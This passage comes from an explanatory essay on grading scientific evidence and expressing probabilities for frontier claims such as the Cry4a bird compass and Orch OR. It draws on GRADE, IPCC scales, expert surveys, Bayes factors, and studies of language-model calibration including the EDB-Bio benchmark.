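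No measurement of coherence could explain why there is experience. If Cry4a is the compass, that explains how a bird detects a direction, but not whether the bird has any experience of it. Orch OR is meant to explain experience. Penrose began with the argument that human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a computer could do and so must draw on physics that no computer can simulate. Most logicians reject this argument, and even if it were sound, it would concern what people can work out, not why working it out feels like anything. Orch OR addresses that question by postulating that each collapse is a moment of experience. Even if an experiment made the astonishing discovery of 20 billion tubulins in superposition in a living neuron, that postulate would still need to be defended.

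## Grading the evidence behind each claim

The sentence "Birds navigate by quantum effects in a protein in their eyes" contains at least three claims that need separate evidence grades: that birds have a magnetic compass, that the compass is a radical-pair reaction, and that the reaction takes place in a particular protein. The evidence is very good for the first claim and much weaker for the third. The sentence is true only if all three claims are true, so it can't be better supported than the weakest of them.

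### Splitting a claim into parts

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes writing every scientific claim as *C* = Claim(*h*, *s*, *b*, *m*). Here *h* is the hypothesis, *s* is the strength of the claim, *b* is its boundary (the organisms, materials or conditions it covers) and *m* is its modal status, such as possible, supported or demonstrated. Li designed the format for AI systems that do research, but it also suits a chatbot that explains other people's results.

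Li's descriptions of strength and modal status overlap, since "possible", "supported" and "demonstrated" appear in both. They are easier to keep apart if strength means how much a speaker asserts in stating the hypothesis and modal status means how firmly the speaker asserts it. With these definitions, three sentences about Cry4a compare as follows.

| Sentence | Strength | Boundary | Modal status |
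|---|---|---|---|
| "In the test tube, a 30-millitesla field lowers the yield of radicals in robin Cry4a." | One effect on one reaction | Purified robin protein in a strong field | Demonstrated |
| "Cry4a may be part of the robin's compass." | A contribution to the compass | Living robins in the Earth's field | Possible |
| "Cry4a is the compass of migratory birds." | The whole sensor | All migratory birds in the Earth's field | Demonstrated |

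The evidence supports the first two sentences but not the third. Adding "may" to the third would correct how certain it sounds, but the claim would still be too broad, because researchers have studied the protein and the compass in only a few species.

Li's rule for correcting a claim also guards against too much caution. It is written

Cal(*C*, *E*, *V*) = Max(↓*C* ∩ *L*(*E*)).

↓*C* is the set of all versions of the claim that are no stronger than the original. *L*(*E*) is the set of claims that the evidence *E* supports, given the method of evaluation *V*. The writer should report the strongest version that belongs to both sets. "Somebody has suggested that a protein might respond to magnets" belongs to both, but the rule excludes it because it is far from the strongest. There may be more than one strongest version. Of the first two sentences in the table, one is firmer and the other is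 broader, so neither is a weaker form of the other, and a good answer about Cry4a needs both.

Li also recommends stating the nearest stronger claim that the evidence does not support. For example, after describing the test-tube result, a chatbot could add that nobody has shown the same response in a bird's eye in a magnetic field as weak as the Earth's. Otherwise, readers might assume that someone has, even if every sentence in the answer is accurate.

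Li suggests judging what the evidence supports by seven things: how direct the test is, how independent it is of whoever or whatever proposed the hypothesis, whether others can reproduce it, how large the effect is, whether the test establishes a cause, whether the result carries over to other settings, and what negative results exist. Li also offers a ladder of seven levels, from a mere proposal (L0) to a claim that can support a drug or other application (L6). The list seems more useful than the ladder, because a claim can meet the conditions of a higher level while missing a lower one. The robin experiments, for example, included the kind of intervention that L4 requires, since the team altered the protein and saw the radicals change. But L3 requires support from independent data or an independent experiment, and the closest follow-up came from an overlapping team.

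### How medicine, climate science and astrobiology assign grades

The best-known system for grading evidence in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers use it to rate the whole body of evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. The question is usually whether a treatment affects some outcome. In the standard version, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (from different patients, treatments or outcomes), imprecise estimates and probable publication bias. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

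GRADE would handle the xenon experiment sensibly. If the researchers allocated the mice at random, the evidence would start at high, drop a level because the sample was small, and drop at least one more if the claim were about people. GRADE would work less well for Cry4a because it puts little weight on evidence about mechanisms. Researchers can learn a great deal from the altered proteins about why Cry4a responds to a magnetic field, but a reviewer interested in the bird's sense of direction would have to mark that evidence down as indirect. Most frontier claims would be rated low or very low, and the ratings would hardly distinguish the Cry4a compass from Orch OR.

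The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has two scales. For *confidence*, its authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five levels from very low to very high. The *likelihood* scale attaches words to probability ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
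| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

With two scales, an assessment panel can say it has high confidence that an outcome has an even chance, which it could not do with a single scale. But panels normally give a likelihood only when their confidence in the finding is high, so most frontier claims would not get one. Agreement is also harder to interpret in a small field, where most specialists may have joined because they found the idea promising. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) reports that statements with very low confidence are almost entirely absent from the final reports. A panel can leave such claims out, but a chatbot has to respond when somebody asks about one.

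In astrobiology, James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale in 2021. It has seven levels:

1. Researchers detect a signal that life is known to produce.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show or predict that life could produce the signal in that environment.
4. They show that all known non-biological sources are implausible there.
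5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. Further observations rule out alternative explanations that others proposed after the announcement.
7. Independent follow-up observations find behaviour that life in that environment should show.

Of the three scales, this one best shows what work remains. By analogy, the loss of orientation in radio noise is a signal that a radical-pair compass should produce, but researchers have not excluded every other explanation for it, so the compass would have trouble passing the fourth level. The scale works less well for ideas that start from theory. Orch OR grew out of an argument about mathematics and a proposal about gravity, so there is no signal to put at the first level. A low position on the scale would not show whether experimenters had looked for a signal and found none, or had never looked.

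### Asking the experts

If no panel has graded a claim, a survey can at least show what scientists think of it. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tried to make such surveys quick enough to repeat often. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond, on a five-point scale, to the statement that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Nearly every invitation came from someone at the scientist's own institution.

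Of those invited, 6,807 (33.9%) responded, compared with between 7% and 25% in comparable surveys. Agreement was 93.2%, which seems low for a claim that hardly any biologist disputes. The wording partly explains this. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. When the team later asked scientists there whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, without the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", 142 of 143 agreed. Vickers and colleagues therefore advise comparing results obtained with the same method and wording against a baseline of about 93% for a solid consensus, rather than against 100%.

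Agreement also fell from 95.2% halfway through the survey to 93.2% at the end, after a reminder went out. If people who agree tend to reply sooner, a survey with few responses may overstate the consensus.

The group used the method again in February 2024 and got replies from 44.6% of the 1,176 astrobiologists it reached. About 86.5% of those who replied agreed that at least basic extraterrestrial life is likely to exist. Nobody has detected such life, so their agreement rests on reasoning about how common suitable planets are and how easily life begins. A chatbot should therefore report expert opinion separately, alongside the evidence grade. The pilot has since grown into C-SCOPE, a polling network based at Durham University, and more than 80 institutions have provisionally signed up for 2024–27. The network would be well suited to a question about the Cry4a compass but does not appear to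 have asked one.

Consciousness researchers have been surveyed more often. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked people at two conferences in 2025 which theories of consciousness they found most promising, and let them choose several. The most popular was global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. 39% chose it, and 11% chose quantum theories.

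| Main field | Respondents | Chose quantum theories |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 77 | 4 (5%) |
| Philosophy | 72 | 7 (10%) |
| Psychology | 57 | 8 (14%) |
| Other, including non-academic | 41 | 7 (17%) |
| All | 247 | 26 (11%) |

The differences between fields come from a handful of people and were not statistically significant, but overall support for quantum theories seems fairly stable. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022), in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, surveyed 166 consciousness researchers at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. About 9% found quantum theories promising, compared with 10% of respondents at the association's 2025 meeting.

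These numbers are weak evidence of how many researchers believe Orch OR. Someone can find a theory promising without thinking it true, and "quantum theories" also covers the separate theory that consciousness causes collapse. The samples were also partly self-selected, since about a fifth of the people registered for the 2025 association meeting and about a quarter of those registered for the other conference responded. *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (2018), which recruited 106 experts and 143 non-experts through social media, includes a warning that its respondents may have been more favorable to the field than scientists in general.

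Even so, a survey is a better guide to opinion than the number of papers. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (2021), a review of 68 articles describing 29 theories, found that quantum theories were among those with the most articles. A chatbot that judged support by the number of articles would rank quantum theories alongside global workspace theory, which had more than three times as much support in the 2025 survey.

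### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts may hardly matter for a famous claim within one science. Physicists agreed with the COVID-19 statement at almost the same rate as everyone else, 93.5%. Vickers and colleagues prefer broad samples, partly because organisers can use the phrase "true expert" to exclude critics and partly because narrow samples are small. They accept that the right breadth depends on how many fields a question spans.

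Broad definitions of "scientist" can also mislead, because a count of dissenters means little unless we know the size of the group they come from. More than a thousand people have signed the Discovery Institute's statement of dissent from evolutionary theory, but the signatories include surgeons, civil engineers and computer scientists. Vickers and colleagues estimate that at least ten million people worldwide are scientists by such a loose definition, so a thousand dissenters would be compatible with 99.99% agreement.

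The problem is harder for Orch OR because no single field covers it. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, judge such theories by three standards: whether the physics could work in warm, wet neural tissue, whether the theory explains how a quantum process becomes an experience, and whether experiments could distinguish it from classical alternatives. Physicists are best placed to judge the first, philosophers the second and neuroscientists the third. The 2025 survey had no separate category for physicists, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the views of the people best qualified to judge whether a superposition could last in a microtubule.

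Asking each group about the part it understands therefore makes more sense than averaging everyone's opinion of the whole. Orch OR is correct only if all its parts are, so enthusiasm among philosophers could not make up for a fatal objection from physics.

Assessing the Cry4a compass also takes several kinds of expert, including chemists who study electron spin and biologists who test birds. Many have built their careers on the radical-pair hypothesis, which is a reason to trust their optimism a little less and to pay particular attention when they report problems, as Hore did with the compass's calculated sensitivity.

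### Whether models can reproduce experts' grades

To test whether language models can grade evidence, researchers have hidden grades that experts assigned and asked the models to supply them. Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 sentences from IPCC reports that ended with a confidence level in brackets, and removed the level from 300 of them. Random guessing among the four possible levels would be right 25% of the time, and three educated non-experts were right about 36% of the time. GPT-4, the strongest model in that 2023 test, scored 44.3%, or 47.0% when it first saw four examples. The models tended to overstate the confidence level of statements that the IPCC had marked low or medium.

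Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that two years later the best general-purpose language model did only slightly better without a web search, at 48.7%. A far smaller model they trained on the remaining IPCC sentences reached 53.7%. They also varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could use to reason before it answered.

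| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Accuracy on IPCC statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 | Up to 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

Lacombe and colleagues' accuracy figures don't fully support their conclusion that longer reasoning consistently makes calibration worse. Accuracy was the same with the longest reasoning as with none, and the gain from a little reasoning was ten sentences out of 300, which could easily be chance. The evidence that longer reasoning increases overconfidence is stronger. The model's average grade was 6% above the experts' with no reasoning and 21.3% above with 384 tokens. When the model had to reproduce the International Agency for Research on Cancer's grades for possible causes of cancer, the excess also rose, from 15.6% to 35.6%. Both tests measure agreement with experts, whereas calibration measures how often claims prove true.

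With web search, the best model's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. But the test sentences come from public reports that print the grade straight after the sentence, so the model may simply have looked up the answer instead of weighing the evidence. A chatbot should look up an expert grade when there is one, but that would not help with the Cry4a compass, which no panel has graded.

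Models have also done poorly at grading medical evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), two models had to classify the quality of the evidence in systematic reviews, which medical researchers commonly rate with GRADE. They were right 32.1% and 38.8% of the time. The stronger model, GPT-5, did well when the correct answer was yes, but had persistent trouble recognising when there was no evidence. Across all the review questions, the weaker model's accuracy rose from about 50% for reviews with fewer than ten citations to nearly 80% for those with more than a hundred. This suggests that models may be less accurate on frontier topics, where the literature is usually small.

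*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 22 openly available models assigned one of four evidence grades to short medical claims. Their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical classifier that used the models' internal activations did better, with a median AUROC of 0.718, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the classifier's signal came from the wording of the claims, and it did not carry over to other topics or grading systems, so the result may not show that the models represent the strength of evidence without reporting it.

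The test was also close to impossible. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 came from single trials that software had ranked by risk of bias. A medical expert could not have told from one sentence about a trial's result how well the researchers had run it. Still, the test shows that a model should not grade the evidence for a claim when it has only the claim itself.

The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a service a D when it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit, and an I when the evidence is insufficient. Tayebi Arasteh graded both "very low". Only 19 of the claims had a D, so this barely affects the results, but a chatbot that merged the two categories would dismiss ideas that nobody has tested.

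The models in these tests are all much weaker than today's best, which may do better. No one has yet given a model the full evidence on a set of frontier claims and compared its grades with those of specialists who had read the same papers.

### Grades for the eight claims

The grades below use five labels. *Strong* means direct tests with good controls support the claim as worded. *Moderate* means several lines of evidence support it but a decisive test is missing. *Weak* means the support comes from one small study or from conflicting results. *Unsupported* means no observation yet favours the claim over the alternatives. *Refuted* means good tests contradict it. None of the eight claims is graded *Refuted*.

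| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Migratory birds orient by the Earth's magnetic field | Strong | Caged birds change direction when researchers turn the field. |
| 2. Radical-pair reactions respond to magnetic fields | Strong | Chemists routinely observe the response in fields of a few millitesla. |
| 3. Robin Cry4a does so in the test tube | Strong | Replacing single amino acids changed the radicals and their response. |
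| 4. Cry4a radical pairs are the birds' compass | Moderate | Radio noise disorients birds at predicted frequencies, but nobody has disabled Cry4a in a migratory bird. |
| 5. Radical pairs explain weak-field effects in other organisms | Weak | Some results fit, but a very large repeat of two fly experiments found no effect. |
| 6. Nuclear spin alters anaesthesia | Weak | The evidence comes from one study of 80 mice. |
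| 7. Quantum states in microtubules affect how neurons work | Unsupported | Nobody has shown that such a state changes what a neuron does. |
| 8. Consciousness arises from quantum collapse in microtubules | Unsupported | Nobody has observed the shared superposition that the theory needs. |

Few specialists would dispute the first grade. The second depends on which field strengths the claim covers. If it covered fields as weak as the Earth's, "moderate" would be fairer, because the clearest demonstration used an artificial molecule. A strict grader might also lower the third grade to "moderate" until a wholly independent laboratory repeats the measurements.

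Experts would disagree most about the fourth claim. Some would grade the evidence "weak" because the calculated response to the Earth's field is far too small, and because the radio-noise results would also fit a similar radical pair in another protein. The case for Cry4a depends largely on where it occurs in the eye and on the shortcomings of the other candidates. Others would choose "moderate" because the frequency prediction was risky and succeeded. "Moderate" seems right for a radical-pair compass in general but slightly generous for Cry4a.

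The fifth claim covers too many organisms for one grade to be very informative. Someone who studies the body clocks of flies might reasonably grade the effect on those clocks higher than the rest. A grader impressed by the 30% difference between isotopes might grade the sixth claim "moderate", but one independent replication would be stronger evidence than the size of that difference.

Supporters of quantum biology would probably want the seventh claim graded "weak" and cite the experiments on light in purified microtubules, but those experiments did not involve working neurons.

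The eighth claim attracts objections from both sides. Some of Orch OR's defenders would point to the anaesthesia experiment in rats, but a classical theory fits that result equally well. Some critics would say "refuted" because of Tegmark's calculation, but the defenders dispute its assumptions. *Illuminating consciousness* (Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues, 2026) labels quantum theories as a group "speculative; contested as unfalsifiable", and gives the same label to theories in which the brain filters a consciousness that exists outside it. "Speculative" is fair, but "unfalsifiable" is too sweeping for Orch OR, since an experiment could in principle measure how long a superposition lasts in a microtubule.

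Claims 7 and 8 have the same grade but are not equally probable. Orch OR requires quantum states in microtubules to affect neurons, and also requires a new theory of gravity and an unexplained link between collapse and experience.

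## Turning evidence into a probability

Claims 7 and 8 are both graded *Unsupported*, so their grades cannot show that claim 8 is less likely, but probabilities can. Probabilities also help a chatbot work out how far evidence for one claim should change its confidence in another, such as how much the robin's compass should affect anyone's view of quantum consciousness.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

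The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. For a claim *H* and a finding *E*, Bayes' rule is

new odds of *H* = old odds of *H* × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false).

The fraction is the *Bayes factor*. If a finding is equally probable whether or not the claim is true, its Bayes factor is 1 and the odds stay the same, however remarkable the finding is.

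I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six has a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of loading. Any other number has a factor of 4/5. A fair die still lands on six sometimes, so there will be some evidence for a false claim. Alan Turing noticed that the Bayes factors in favour of a false claim average exactly 1. Someone who reported only the sixes could therefore make a strong case that a fair die was loaded.

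The *weight of evidence* is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Turing measured it in decibans, taking ten times the base-10 logarithm. Because Bayes factors multiply, their weights add. Evidence against a claim has a negative weight. I. J. Good thought that one deciban, a Bayes factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive.

| Bayes factor | Weight (decibans) | A 1% claim becomes | A 50% claim becomes |
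|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2% | 55% |
| 2 | 3 | 2% | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 20 | 13 | 17% | 95% |
| 100 | 20 | 50% | 99% |

### Two worked cases

The probabilities in these cases are made up to illustrate the method.

Suppose someone argues that Cry4a is the birds' compass, that quantum states in microtubules therefore affect neurons, and that consciousness therefore arises from quantum collapse. A reader gives the first step a probability of 0.3, the second 0.2 if the first is true, and the third 0.1 if both are true. The probability that all three are true is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

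That is the right calculation for a chain in which every step must hold, but claim 8 does not depend on claim 4. Orch OR requires quantum states in microtubules to affect neurons, but it does not depend on how birds navigate. If Cry4a turned out to have no role in navigation, Orch OR's supporters would lose only an analogy. Without the bird step, and with the other two numbers unchanged, the probability of claim 8 is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, more than three times as high. A chatbot that multiplied probabilities down the list of claims would make Orch OR look less probable than the chatbot's own numbers implied.

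The second case treats the birds as an analogy, which is how people usually bring them into the argument. Suppose the reader gives Orch OR a probability of 1%, and then a decisive experiment shows that Cry4a is the compass. This result might be slightly more probable if Orch OR is true, since evolution would already have found a use for quantum states at least once. If the result has a probability of 60% when Orch OR is true and 50% when it is false, the Bayes factor is 1.2. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1.2:99, and the probability of Orch OR rises from 1% to about 1.2%. By Good's standard, the reader would hardly notice the change.

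It would take about 25 independent findings of this strength to bring Orch OR to even odds, and further bird experiments would not be independent. They all bear on Orch OR through the same premise, that delicate quantum states can do useful work in warm tissue, and they can at most make that premise certain. If the reader already gave the premise a probability of 80%, and Orch OR requires it, certainty would raise the probability of Orch OR only from 1% to 1.25%.

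A reader who had given the premise a probability of only 10% would have to raise the probability of Orch OR to 10%, which is a large increase. But the premise would then have to cover the kind of quantum state that Orch OR needs, which is very different from the robin's electron spins.

### What would change the odds a lot

A finding has a large Bayes factor if it would be very surprising if the claim were false. For the Cry4a compass, the obvious experiment is to disable the protein in migratory birds, test their magnetic compass, and check that they can still steer by the stars. Suppose the magnetic compass has a 90% chance of failing if Cry4a is the sensor and a 5% chance if it is not. Failure would then have a Bayes factor of 18 and would raise the claim's probability from 30% to 89%. If the compass still worked, the factor would be about 0.1 and the probability would fall from 30% to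 4%.

Even a good test of a true claim can yield little evidence for it. Good calculates that if such a test yields 16 decibans on average, and the possible results are normally distributed, it has about a one-in-six chance of yielding less than 4.

To support Orch OR, researchers would need to find something in living neurons that the theory predicts and its classical rivals do not, such as the shared superposition in microtubules. This would answer the main objection from physics but be weaker evidence about consciousness, because such states might exist without producing experience. The evidence would be stronger if the states disappeared whenever people lost consciousness, whatever the cause, and if disrupting them ended consciousness without affecting the neurons' ordinary signalling.

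The Bayes factor for Orch OR from the anaesthesia experiment in rats depends on the rival explanation. It is fairly large against the idea that microtubules have nothing to do with anaesthesia, but about 1 against a purely classical theory, which fits the result equally well.

### Where the starting probability comes from

Bayes' rule does not supply the starting probability, or *prior*. Good uses a criminal trial to illustrate the difficulty. The initial probability of guilt is much smaller if the accused could be anyone in the world than if the accused is known to live in the town where the crime took place.

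Orch OR's starting probability also depends on which theories we compare it with. If we divided the probability equally among the 29 theories of consciousness in the 2021 review, Orch OR would start at about 3%, but that leaves no probability for a correct theory that nobody has proposed yet. If we compared it with other theories that need new fundamental physics, it would start much lower. Even odds aren't neutral either, since 29 competing theories can't all have a 50% chance.

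A chatbot can partly avoid this problem by reporting the weight of the evidence separately. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and an enthusiast who starts at 10% can agree that the bird evidence has a Bayes factor of about 1.2. The sceptic moves to 0.12% and the enthusiast to about 12%, so the evidence gives neither much reason to change their mind.

### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

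The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979. If "extraordinary" means "having a very low prior", the maxim follows from Bayes' rule. A claim with a prior of one in a million needs 60 decibans of evidence to reach even odds, whereas a claim with a prior of 10% needs fewer than 10. But people also use the word for anything that sounds strange.

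In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) complains that critics use the maxim to dismiss research that merely departs from the mainstream. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact caused a sudden cold period about 12,900 years ago. Its supporters had found glass spherules and raised levels of iridium in sediments of that age, but two critics still called it an extraordinary claim. Deming follows the philosopher David Hume and would reserve "extraordinary" for claims directly contradicted by a massive number of observations, such as the claim that a piece of lead will hang in the air when someone lets go of it.

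He is right that novelty alone is a poor reason for a low prior. McMahon similarly argues in *Carl Sagan was wrong* that modern science is full of bizarre and counter-intuitive ideas. The radical-pair compass seemed implausible in 1978 because the Earth's field is so weak, but no measurement contradicted it.

Deming's rule is too strict. He counts earlier failures against a claim only if the conditions were identical, so one successful cold fusion experiment with a single changed setting would stand at "one-to-zero" in favour. But failures in similar experiments are evidence too, and so is what physicists know about atomic nuclei. If they weren't, we couldn't use theory to predict the result of an experiment that nobody had run. Deming also treats extraordinary evidence as a very large number of observations, but one well-controlled experiment can have a larger Bayes factor than a thousand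 careless ones, because careless experiments often give positive results even when the claim is false.

A chatbot should explain why Orch OR's prior probability is low rather than call the theory extraordinary. The theory depends on an enormous, long-lived superposition that nobody has observed, an unconfirmed account of gravity, and an unexplained link between collapse and experience.

### False confidence from multiplying guesses

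Breaking a claim into steps can make almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, which came to about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

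According to Arbital, forecasters make several mistakes with this method. They forget to estimate each step's probability as if all the earlier steps had succeeded, or they remember but don't adjust enough. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And because people are reluctant to assign probabilities close to 100%, every extra step lowers the final probability.

A forecaster could easily make the first mistake with Orch OR. They might give Penrose's account of gravity a 5% probability today. But the forecaster has to estimate how probable the account would be if researchers had found 20 billion tubulins in a superposition that collapsed after exactly the time Penrose predicts, and 5% would then be far too low.

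One famous failure does not show that the method is usually wrong, and Arbital accepts that a low early estimate for Trump may have been reasonable. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method because it makes people think through the steps. He says people often use it, with fairly good results, to estimate how many potential customers will complete each stage of a purchase. But a business can count how many customers drop out at each stage, and the numbers for Orch OR are guesses.

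Errors in those guesses multiply. If each of the three probabilities in the first worked case could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be from 0.075% to 4.8%. Stating it as 0.6% makes it look more precise than any of the numbers that went into it. The opposite error is to list many possible routes to a conclusion, which can make almost anything look likely if the list is long enough. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

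Evidence can also overlap. Weights of evidence can be added only if the findings are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. A second experiment with the same equipment may repeat a fault in the first, so it should usually count for less.

### When a range or a grade is better

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence there is. In a comment printed with Good's paper, the philosopher T. Seidenfeld recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" for the total amount of evidence, favourable and unfavourable together. A claim might have a probability of 50% because nobody has tested it, or because a large body of evidence is evenly divided. The next experiment is likely to change the probability much more if the claim is untested.

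A single number is most useful when past frequencies or a well-tested model support it. Chatbots seldom have either for a frontier claim, so a range is usually better. I. J. Good considered probabilities with upper and lower limits more fundamental than exact ones. For the Cry4a compass, a range of 30% to 70% would show that the question is open without implying that anyone can calculate an exact probability. For Orch OR, an upper limit is more useful, and the evidence supports nothing more precise than "probably below 5%".

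An evidence grade is better than a probability when the number would come almost entirely from the prior, or when the claim covers too many cases for one number. Readers learn more about nuclear spin and anaesthesia from "weak, because the evidence is one study of 80 mice" than from "40%". A chatbot that can't explain why it chose 1% rather than 3% should not give either as its estimate.

### EDB-Bio: testing models on real experiments

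In October 2026, Igoe, Grand and colleagues at the company Edison Scientific published *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, a large test of whether language models can turn scientific evidence into probabilities. They built a benchmark called EDB-Bio, with 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, drawn equally from three domains: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits.

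Each hypothesis predicts the result of a real experiment, and the researchers hide that result from the model. They give the model up to 16 related findings, and it outputs a probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. The researchers also reveal the findings one at a time to measure how each one changes the model's confidence. Some findings are closely related to the hypothesis, while others are irrelevant controls.

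One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of a gene called SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. The evidence included two experiments in which the drug raised the gene's activity in other cancer cells. A model the team had trained gave the hypothesis a 20% probability, and the hidden result was an increase.

The main measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 0 or 1. Half the hypotheses in each domain were supported, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

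| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, answering immediately | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, answering immediately | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
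| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, the two frontier models in the test, ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were no better than the score from assigning every hypothesis a 50% probability. Averaged over the three domains, the models' scores were slightly worse.

Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because experiments supported the hypotheses more often than the models predicted. The benchmark's design may explain much of this. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements were significant, and cells needed the gene being tested in about 10% of the pairings of a gene with a cell line. The researchers raised the share of supported hypotheses to 50%, so a model that expected the usual rate would start too low. The catalogue of genetic associations, by contrast, consists mostly of positive results,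 and Claude's calibration error there was 0.08, compared with more than 0.30 in each of the other domains. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

The models also overreacted to single findings. When the untrained Qwen3 model answered immediately, its updates were about eight times too large in decibans. For a finding that led it to multiply the odds by 10 (10 decibans), the outcomes justified multiplying them by about 1.35 (1.3 decibans). The frontier models also overreacted, but less. Random variation between a model's answers somewhat inflates the measured overreaction.

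A model can therefore start with too low a probability and still adjust it too much after each new result. If Claude or GPT did this when discussing quantum biology, it might at first give the Cry4a compass too low a probability, then raise it too far in response to the latest paper.

The team trained the Ibis0 models from Qwen3 using proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its actual probability estimate. Two versions output a probability *p* as text and received a reward of 1 − (*p* − outcome)². A forecast of 80% received 0.96 if the result supported the hypothesis and 0.36 if it did not. The third version, a classifier, output the probability directly and was trained with a different proper scoring rule.

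Training improved calibration in all three versions. The classifier had the best overall score, but its updates on individual findings were still more than twice as large as the outcomes justified, while those of the version that answered immediately were close to the right size. The classifier was also the most sensitive to the order of the findings. Its probability rose about one deciban more when a persuasive finding came first than when the same finding came later.

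Much of the frontier models' disadvantage came from how their probabilities were scaled. When the researchers rescaled the forecasts using hypotheses with known outcomes, Claude's Brier score improved from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT's from 0.288 to 0.206. The Ibis0 classifier, which they also rescaled, still did better, at 0.171. This correction requires a set of similar questions with known answers, which nobody has for theories of consciousness.

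Good probabilities can also help scientists choose what to test next. The team used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way gave about 2.5 times as much information as the one the best frontier model chose when asked directly. Ibis0 had no such advantage when the team asked it to choose directly, so the benefit came from combining its probabilities with an explicit calculation.

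Finally, the researchers trained classifiers on two domains and tested them on the third. The classifiers kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. In two of the three domains, their Brier scores were still worse than the score from always predicting 50%. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses were supported in every domain. If only one in ten new claims in quantum biology is true, a model trained on data where half the hypotheses were supported would assign those claims probabilities that are too high, and its training on genes would not help it distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

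## Choosing words and numbers that readers understand as intended

Suppose a chatbot estimates a 30% to 70% chance that the Cry4a compass is real, and tells readers it is "a serious possibility". Readers will interpret that phrase differently. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, describes encountering this problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 his office reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds he had meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

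### What probability words mean to readers

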